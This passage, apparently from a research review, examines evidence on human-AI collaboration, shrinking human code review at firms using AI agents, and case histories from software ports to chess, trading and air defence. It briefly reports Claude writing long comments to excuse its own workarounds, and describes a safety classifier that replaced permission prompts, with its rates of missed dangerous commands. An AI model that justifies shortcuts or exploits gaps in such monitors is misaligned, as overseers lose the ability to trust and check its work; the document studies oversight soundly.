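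Private information, meaning facts that the person has and the AI lacks, should favour a combination of the two, but many trials give both the same facts. In Merali's supplier task, the brief gave each supplier's price, record of late deliveries and payment terms. A real manager might also know that one supplier was about to lose its best engineers. The doctors in the NOHARM trial worked from the same written cases as the AI and could not examine the patient. These trials test whether people can add judgment to shared facts, so they may understate what people contribute at work. Private information gives people an advantage only while the AI lacks it, so the advantage would end if the manager could add the information to the brief.

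The order of work also seems to matter. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which humans working with AI rarely outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. Doctors gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's answer together than when they made their own diagnosis first. Kahn describes a study of diagnosis with ChatGPT in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the result was worse than ChatGPT alone. These findings count against asking people to commit to an answer first, though the studies used different doctors and cases.

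People may also need a chance to learn when the AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the research had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Human-AI combinations did somewhat better when people got this feedback. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. An explanation may make any answer more persuasive, while feedback lets people find out which explanations to believe. The studies also differed in other ways, so the reanalysis can't show that feedback caused the improvement. If it did, a reviewer who works with the same agent for months and finds out about their mistakes could do better than most participants in these trials.

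Less experienced people often gain most from AI, but this gain is measured against their own earlier work. The 52 clinical studies found larger gains for junior doctors, and the slower translators saved more time. Experts may gain less and still be the only people who can improve on the AI. Chris Kercher, a litigator whom Kahn interviewed, said that senior lawyers often get the most from AI because they can judge its arguments quickly. In a test of legal research by the company Vals AI, lawyers scored 69%, ChatGPT 74% and the best specialised tool 78%, but nobody tested lawyers using these tools, so the legal evidence can't settle this.

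### Editing, choosing and planning

Most trials test whether a person improves an AI's answer by editing it or choosing whether to accept it, and few test whether a person should plan the work. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the parts of a task between the person and the AI beforehand. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the uncertainty range ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

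The 2026 analysis gives more support to dividing the work. Combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts did better than other combinations, whether compared with people alone or with the better party. This makes sense, because a person can't spoil the parts the AI does best if they never touch them. But *AutoAnalysis* treats the finding as exploratory. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In most of those experiments, the experimenters may also have chosen the division themselves, and a person who has to choose it at work may choose badly.

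People also did much of the planning in the "AI alone" conditions. Merali's models received a brief that stated the goal, supplied the facts and specified the length of the answer. In the NOHARM cases, a doctor had already decided what to ask, and specialists had approved each case, adding any missing details. These trials therefore compare AI output based on a human plan with such output after another person has worked on it. They can show that the second person lowers quality, but they don't test what would happen if nobody had written the brief.

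Merali's trial is relevant to the strong claim that a composite can never do better than its human planner. The best models scored above 6 on tasks where unaided professionals averaged 3.5, so they could turn a good brief into far better work than most of the participants could produce. This is evidence against the idea that the people directing AI limit it to their own standard of work. The trial didn't test whether those people also limit it by choosing poor goals, because an experimenter had chosen every goal in advance.

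Testing this would take a different kind of trial, in which people and AI systems get the same loosely stated problem, each decides what to do, and the same agents carry out every plan. The client who had the problem would then judge the results. *Plan-Then-Execute* came closest to this design, but its users revised plans that the AI had already drafted, and their involvement made some of those plans worse.

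## What software firms' records show about human review

Software firms decide for themselves who checks what, whereas in most of the experiments an experimenter decided. The firms' development tools keep a dated record of every pull request, comment, approval and release, covering years of ordinary work. These records are good evidence of how much review took place and how long it took, but much weaker evidence of whether the reviewer understood the code.

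A firm with too much to review can either let work wait or check less of it, and different firms seem to have made different choices. The usual conclusion, however, is that review now holds software back. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026), for example, calls review the next bottleneck.

### A firm that checked less

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer support software told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer per month and set no limit on engineers' use of AI tools. The technology chief and colleagues studied the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

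The company didn't reach the target until the tenth month. An active developer submitted about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and about 44 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of that rise. He et al. compared developers who started using AI in a given month with colleagues whose use didn't change that month, and estimated that AI use raised output by about 46%. The rest of the rise came in early 2026 for all developers at once. It could reflect better models, AI tools missing from the usage logs, or something unrelated to AI. The 46% estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI.

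More people were submitting work by then, so the company's total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages hide how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the shares imply roughly these numbers:

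| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People wrote comments on about two thirds more pull requests than before, so careful review grew, but far more slowly than the work. Of the 210 extra pull requests, about 26 got a written comment, 96 got a human approval without a comment, and 88 got no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is much like what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention for careful reading.

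A silent approval may come from a careful reviewer who found no fault, and by 2026 an AI reviewer had often commented as well. About half of all pull requests already got silent approvals before the company set its target. On the other hand, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which should have given a careful reviewer more to remark on. Reading times would help settle whether reviewers were careless, but the records show only when they commented or approved.

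He and colleagues had no similar company without AI to compare with, so they describe these trends in review without estimating their cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers on 103 software projects, before and after the projects began to use agents, with 228 developers on projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Those trends may still include AI, since a developer can paste in code from a chatbot without leaving any sign of an agent. The comparison is therefore better evidence that using agents on a project didn't cause the change than that AI had no part in it.

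The company regained some speed by checking less. The 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests, counted from the first saved change, rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and fell again in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. Anyone watching only the overall figure could have concluded that the bottleneck had gone, but careful review was no faster than before the rise. The company was sending less work through it and, late in the period, began to let some pull requests through on AI review and automatic approval.

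### Firms that let work wait

The average firm in a much larger set of records kept up its checking and accepted delays. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company that helps other firms track their engineers' work. The data link code on GitHub to tasks in Jira, a program for managing work. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some than at others. The paper compares changes at firms that had adopted agents with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison would be misleading if firms tended to adopt agents just as they were about to grow for other reasons.

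The results have changed as more data came in. Jellyfish announced a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. A much larger version followed in August 2026, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a further revision dated 14 November. The effects of adopting agents in the last two versions were:

| | August | November |
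|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise | +13.7% (borderline) |

An issue is a task in Jira that counts as resolved once the code is in use, so resolved issues measure finished work better than pull requests do. The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, and the November estimate is just above that figure. Five more months of data, from a period when agents were improving, may explain the difference, as may the change in which firms the data cover. Agents now seem to have raised finished work a little, by less than a third as much as they raised the amount of code. Issues could have become larger, which would hide some of the gain. In the August version, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would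 take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

According to Woodruff, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56%. Reviewers took 60% longer to start, and the review itself then took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 39%. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If the combined labour stayed the same, review's share of it rose from about a third to about half.

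Woodruff had argued earlier the same week that most teams respond to the surge in code by approving it with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading these figures. The figures may still overstate how well the industry as a whole reviews code. As Woodruff points out, firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. An average over 655 firms could also include many that cut back on review.

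Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. In 82.8% of the reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, so a firm's capacity for review depends on how many people understand each part of its software. This may be one reason AI helped less with old code at the company He and colleagues studied. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. Another possible reason is that the newer repositories used more modern technology, which may suit AI better.

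### More code or worse code

Review could have slowed because agents produce more code or because their code is harder to approve. If volume is the cause, agents that write faster will make the queue longer, but if the problem is poor drafts, agents that write better code could shorten it.

Volume alone doesn't easily explain the slowdown at the firms in the Jellyfish data. Review labour rose about as much as lines of code, and more than the number of pull requests. With that much extra reviewing, waits should have stayed about the same or fallen, but they rose by more than half. The November figures also imply that the average pull request had only about 6% more lines.

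The extra comments and the August version's finding that a larger share of changes needed revision both suggest that the code itself took more work to approve. Some of the comments may have come from AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, but Woodruff reports that people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. The labour figures are the weak point in this argument because they are estimates, not timesheet records.

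He and colleagues found less evidence of poor drafts. They compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments. But they didn't go through more rounds of review, which faulty drafts should need. Perhaps reviewers took longer to understand the code but found little to change. The AI-written pull requests may also have covered more complex work, which adjusting for size wouldn't fully correct for.

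Automatic checks catch some bad drafts before anyone reads them. CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing software, analyzed 28 million runs across thousands of teams, according to O'Reilly. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, where finished changes go, fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, a five-year low. Rejecting a change that doesn't build takes no human judgment, so some of the extra code probably fails without a reviewer seeing it. A few very active teams may account for most of the 59% rise, in which case the typical team may not have written much more code.

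Open-source projects let strangers submit work, so their maintainers can receive many poor submissions at once. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) reports that in January 2026 cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying people to report security flaws after a surge of low-quality AI-generated reports had taken up its maintainers' attention and produced few useful findings.

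### Faults that a revert count can miss

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because something broke. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Their number per developer rose 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. The share should have risen if thinner review had let more bad code through. Similarly, Woodruff reports that in the Jellyfish data, bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents, even though each developer produced more code.

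Reducing human review may have done little harm. In the coding experiment described earlier, people fixed only 39% of the defects that the automatic checks had missed, so a firm may lose less than it expects when people review less. The automated reviewers may also have caught many of the defects that people used to catch.

But reverts mostly reveal faults that someone notices soon and can trace to one change. A security hole may stay hidden for years, and there is no particular point at which code that is hard to maintain has to be reverted. Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it if an agent can write the fix in minutes, so reverts could fall while faults rise.

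Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, which is consistent with that possibility. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that in the week or two after an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. They treat this as suggestive because they had no data on which files each fix changed. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage. The Jellyfish data can't settle the question either because, as Woodruff notes, they don't include outages.

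Reverts also don't measure what reviewers learn by reading code. Code review spreads knowledge of the software as well as catching defects. If people read less of the code, fewer of them will know it well enough to review the next change. A firm could then lose review capacity for years before any measure of quality changed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes directly testing people's understanding of their work. Independent auditors would choose a recent piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. A fairly small sample could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one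 failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects were producing more code, but human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line. Reviewers left far fewer per line on code from automated accounts that submit work from fleets of agents. Comments per line is a crude measure, because wordier code lowers it even if reviewers say as much about each change. Still, the results suggest that the heaviest users of agents get the least human comment per line.

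### AI reviewers as relief

If people can't keep up with AI-written code, a firm can also use AI to review it. GitHub introduced an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. It comments on pull requests, but a project's maintainers still decide what to accept. Xu and colleagues studied 3,937 open-source projects, comparing 689 maintainers who worked with Copilot Reviewer to 1,902 who did not.

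After Copilot Reviewer arrived, the maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people rose sharply in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. Quick, predictable feedback may encourage contributors to submit more, and a person still has to decide on every submission.

Review became slightly more efficient for some work. At any given moment, a person's pull request was about 4% more likely to go through if Copilot had reviewed it, while a bot's was 21.5% less likely to. The benefit shrank as pull requests got longer, which suggests that the AI reviewer helps least with the reviews that take people the most time.

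Nearly all of these bots follow fixed rules, such as proposing an update when a component has a new version. Coding agents accounted for only 1.7% of pull requests. Maintainers may also have started using the AI reviewer when their projects were getting busy, in which case some of the extra work would have come anyway.

The firms' records also suggest that an AI reviewer saves little human time if a person still has to approve every change. Most firms in the Jellyfish data had AI review tools, yet their reviews took much longer than before. The company that He and colleagues studied reduced the load on its reviewers by accepting a growing share of pull requests without human review. When an AI reviewer only advises, it gives the person more to read. Letting it decide on some changes by itself reduces the number of human decisions, but its mistakes then go straight into the product. He and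 colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate how good these reviewers are.

### Losses before and after review

Even instant review might not lead to many more releases. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when unrecorded use of AI was less common. Other changes over the year could look like effects of AI, so they checked by running the same comparison for coding tools that don't use AI.

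For developers who adopted autocomplete, an agent that works alongside them and an agent that works alone, output rose by these multiples:

| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The multiple shrinks about sevenfold between lines of code and pull requests, then roughly halves between pull requests and releases. Colleagues' review of pull requests can explain only the second, smaller drop. Much of the first may come from wordy code and abandoned attempts. Some may also come from developers checking their agents' work before submitting it. That is also a human limit, but adding reviewers wouldn't relieve it.

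Even the second drop may be largely due to steps other than review. After someone approves a pull request, people still have to test the product as a whole, decide what to include and choose a release date. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) places the bottleneck at "everything after the code", which fits these figures better than a bottleneck at review alone. Demirer and colleagues' estimated elasticity of 0.25 between machine output and human effort doesn't show which of these steps is short of people.

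The count of releases may also understate progress. A release with twice as many improvements still counts as one, and a team that releases on a fixed monthly schedule can't show any gain. Quartz (2026) adds that code may take months to ship and that agents able to work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, so part of the gap may be due to delay. The data also leave out companies' internal software.

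### Demand for more software

Even if a firm removed every human delay, it would still need people to use its software. Demirer and colleagues found that since mid-2025 the number of new applications had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience.

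Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra applications are poor or whether users have trouble finding the good ones. Either way, approving pull requests faster would not have been enough to win more users. If the applications are poor, more careful human judgment about what to build might have helped, and the bottleneck would be planning rather than review.

Weak demand doesn't explain the queues inside firms very well. A firm that has run out of useful things to build should have idle reviewers, unless its engineers are writing code to raise a count. The company with the doubling target was counting pull requests, so He and colleagues looked for signs that engineers had padded the numbers. Pull requests had become larger, and the number of new features per developer had more than doubled, which is evidence against engineers simply splitting their work into more pieces. It doesn't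 show that customers wanted the features.

In the November version of Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Both figures come from a model in which slow review limits output, so the gap between them isn't further evidence that it does. The higher figure would mean more than four times as much software, and the marketplaces give some reason to doubt that people would use it all. Business software may be different, because a firm's existing customers often ask for particular improvements.

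### What developers say

People at AI companies describe a loss of understanding as well as a lack of time. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the result.

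These are remarks by a few people at companies that use AI unusually heavily. Elsewhere, opinions differ widely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on practitioners' public writing, including a LinkedIn post announcing that Claude Code has solved the review bottleneck and an article arguing that code written partly by AI is harder to review than code written entirely by AI or entirely by people. Such posts can reveal possible causes, but they can't show how common each one is, because people with strong views or something to sell are more likely to post.

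Chen and Stratton supplemented their data with 21 interviews. According to Woodruff, one engineer said AI-generated changes had caused outages at their company, which then required a senior developer to approve all AI-generated code. That rule may prevent some outages, but it also gives more work to senior developers, who may already be stretched. A paper by He and colleagues cites earlier research in which AI-assisted programming left more maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers.

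## Case histories of people directing or giving way to machines

Case histories record individual decisions that are lost in averages over hundreds of firms. Some come from fields that automated long before software firms had agents. In some cases, the person made fewer, larger decisions as the machine improved. In others, the person no longer added anything useful, or stayed because a rule required it.

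### Fewer, larger decisions

Bun is a program that runs and packages code written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Using a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5, Sumner did it in 11 days in May 2026, with about $165,000 worth of computing. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025.)

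The only two big decisions Sumner names are to convert the whole program at once and to translate it almost line for line so that the team would still recognise it. Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate particular Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Claude applied the guide to all 1,448.

From then on, Sumner directed loops instead of agents. In a typical loop, one copy of Claude wrote code, two others searched it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner ran about 50 of these loops, or four to five a day. At the peak, four ran at once with 16 copies of Claude in each. So although 64 agents were working, Sumner was supervising four loops, close to the three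 or so sessions that most developers manage.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the loop and left Claude to fix the code. Early on, copies of Claude kept disrupting each other's unsaved work, so Sumner changed the loop to block the commands responsible. Later, Claude began writing long comments to excuse its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Each decision affected many thousands of lines of code.

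Tests did most of the checking. Bun's existing test suite, which had more than a million individual checks, was written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so the same tests worked on the new version. Sumner also read a lot of the new code beside the original, and merged it once every test passed on all six platforms. At least 19 new bugs still got through, all since fixed. One came from a kind of check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of released programs. The check contained a step that the program needed, so a feature worked in developers' builds but broke in the released one. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

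Stephen Toub ported GitHub's agent software more gradually, replacing one component per pull request while colleagues kept adding features. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the port took about $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of Toub's time, spread over 14.5 weeks in which GitHub shipped 135 releases. If three weeks means 120 hours, Toub spent a little under an hour on each of the 128 pull requests, including planning. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes how Toub split the work on one component among 15 agent sessions on separate branches. The existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program, ran against the new code throughout.

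GitHub promoted the port of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates of the engineer, Toub, reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. The three-week figure does not include their hours.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes choosing to combine two ideas that worked on a much simpler problem, and then finding the setting in which they might work on the real one. Claude then made suggestions that left Alpöge "in awe", and it "far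 outpaced" Alpöge near the end.

It is less clear how often Alpöge had to step in. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, describes extensive guidance over months. But Alpöge's own timeline covers about six weeks, from a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October to a proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), human experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann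 Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker took less than 28 minutes.

None of the people in charge of these projects could have read everything the AI produced. The table assumes Long and colleagues' reading speed of 20 to 40 lines a minute, though a mathematical proof would take far longer to read.

| Project | Lines | Hours to read once | Length of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 1 million | 420 to 840 | 11 days |
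| GitHub's agent software | 800,000 | 330 to 670 | 14.5 weeks |
| Riemann proof | 17 million | 7,000 to 14,000 | about 6 weeks |

In the Riemann case, experts' understanding lagged behind the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts couldn't make sense of the outline Alpöge published with the proof, and that one of them took it seriously only because of the Lean version.

### What these cases do to the strong claim

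These cases are the best evidence against the strong claim that a human-AI system can't outdo its human planner. Even if Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years were ten times too high, the port would still have gone about ten times faster than one engineer working alone.

Sumner wasn't the only planner, because people had been making decisions about Bun since 2021 and the old code recorded them. Engineer's Codex points out that a rewrite suits agents because the existing program serves as the specification, whereas people often discover what they want from a new product by trial and error. In Liang's terms, few of the decisions in a port are novel, so a port is weak evidence of how many human decisions a new product needs.

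A project at OpenAI is harder to explain in this way. Three engineers directed the company's Codex agent to build a product from an empty repository. After five months the product had about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The engineers still made many more decisions per line than Sumner did (about one pull request for every 670 lines), but they could hardly have written that much code themselves. The line count doesn't measure the product's quality.

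On quality, the Riemann proof is the strongest case, because the planner describes being outpaced by the AI. Marcus argues that the AI couldn't have found the proof on its own, and *Transformation* agrees that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the human's expertise. Anthropic's August 2026 report gives this some support, since Claude had tried to resolve the hypothesis and produced only a partial result about the same function, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined. But by November newer models were available and OpenAI had made its October announcement, so the August attempt can't show what Claude would have done in November without Alpöge.

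Even if Alpöge's guidance was essential, that supports only the weak claim, that a person limits the decisions that pass through them. Alpöge's choice of direction may have determined whether there was a proof, but it didn't limit the later steps to Alpöge's own speed or ability, because Lean could check those steps without anyone understanding them. Tests served a similar purpose at Bun and GitHub. Without such checks, someone has to judge the result by reading it, and the hours in the table become a real limit.

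### Chess teams

Chess has a longer record of people working with machines that kept improving. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where each player could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

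In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, didn't reach the quarter-finals. Kasparov credited the amateurs' win to their skill in directing their programs to look deeply at the right positions. Chess programs then had known weaknesses, such as misjudging blocked positions however deeply they calculated, and a person who recognised such a position had good reason to override the program.

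The advantage then shrank. At a similar event in 2014, human-computer teams reportedly won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. If each of the 95 wins had been equally likely to go to either side, a gap at least that wide would appear about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that people still helped. In 2017 an engine won another such event, and the best team with a person came third. A single tournament can't show exactly when teams lost their advantage, but by the override arithmetic they should lose it once engines no longer have blind spots.

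Correspondence chess may be an exception, but its results don't show whether the players add anything to their engines. Players have days to choose each move, the rules of the game's international federation allow engines, and people still compete for the title. They plan the game by picking the opening and deciding which lines of play the engine should examine for longest. The great majority of top games now end in draws, either because all the players direct their engines very well or because the engines would draw with each other whoever directed them. To find out which, organisers would have to enter some engines without a human player and give them the same amount of time.

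### Trading faster than people can react

In electronic trading, people gave way to machines because they were too slow, whereas in chess they had stopped improving the quality of play. People need about a fifth of a second to react even to a simple signal, while trading programs respond to a price change in millionths of a second. A trader who approved every order would act after the price had moved and lose the trade to rivals. So people choose the strategy, set limits on how much the program may buy or lose, and decide when to switch it off.

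According to the American regulators' joint report on the crash of 6 May 2010, an investment firm started a program that day to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Someone had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs rapidly resold the contracts to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. Share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. Then an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

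The five-second pause was too short for a person to work out what had happened. People had decided on it in advance, when they wrote the rule. American stock markets also have longer halts that give people time to think. These stop all trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7% in a day, and again if it falls by 13%. They took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

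A failure at the trading firm Knight Capital shows what can happen when nobody approves orders and there are no automatic limits either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later described the events. Before 1 August 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, the new instructions activated disused code on that server, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made about four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

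Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the messages weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. During the crisis, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code on those as well. Bainbridge had described this difficulty, in which a person who gets control only after a fast system has failed must diagnose it while losses mount. The Commission faulted Knight for lacking automatic controls that could have stopped orders once the firm's exposure passed a set limit. Such controls would probably have helped far more than a faster response from staff.

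### Switching off the permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who grew tired of approving actions could either run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to maintain, or turn off every check. Even before there was a safer option, experienced users often let the agent run without manual approval.

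In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a mode in which Claude makes the permission decisions. Before each action runs, a classifier model labels it safe or dangerous. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans, but not for enterprise customers. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking the person for permission.

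Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The developer blog Hyrax reports that in a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, people stopped 143 (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

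The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. If people also checked every command and caught these at their average rate, they would stop about 16 of them, and a tired person would stop about six. But they would have to answer a prompt for every command. They would probably do better if the classifier sent them only the doubtful ones.

These figures omit the false alarm rate, which matters as much as the catch rate because a classifier could stop 89% of dangerous commands by blocking many safe ones too. People in a test may also take less care than people with their own files at stake. Anthropic benefits when its agent runs longer without interruption. Its team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but this may be because keen users of agents adopt it first.

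Hyrax also notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Plans are probably wrong more often than single commands are dangerous, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone. But it suggests that people who approve individual actions with little scrutiny still take an active part in planning, where each decision covers more work.

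### Air defence

Air defence has the same speed problem as trading, but mistakes can kill people. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second and first detected by radar 25 kilometres away will arrive in under 28 seconds. Ships' guns such as the American Phalanx, and land-based missile systems such as Patriot, therefore have automatic modes in which the computer can detect a target, select it and fire. People decide when to use these modes, monitor them and can stop them. In slower modes, a person authorises every launch. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows systems to fire without a person approving each shot.

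A person overseeing a machine may not catch its mistakes. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed they were the target and fired.

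The inquiry found that the crew had been trained mainly to recognise threats in general, rather than to spot false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They could overrule the computer but had almost no independent evidence for doing so, so their decision added little. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. A slower decision would have been better here, but the same delay could have killed a crew facing a real missile.

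### Roles kept by rule

American airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, although autopilots handle most of the flying and can land many airliners in fog. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency finished a study of whether one pilot could be alone at the controls while the other rested during the cruise. It concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as current practice in today's cockpits. Airlines pay for the extra pilot as protection against rare emergencies. In January 2009, after geese disabled both engines of an airliner over New York, its pilots landed it on the Hudson River and all 155 people aboard survived. No one knows how often having two pilots prevents a disaster, because no passenger airline flies with only one for comparison.

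In medicine, whether a machine may decide alone often depends on the decision. A California law that took effect in 2025 lets health insurers use AI to assess claims, but only a licensed clinician may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. In 2018, by contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system called IDx-DR to screen diabetic patients for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. Patients who test positive see an eye specialist, so the system replaces the clinician only in screening.

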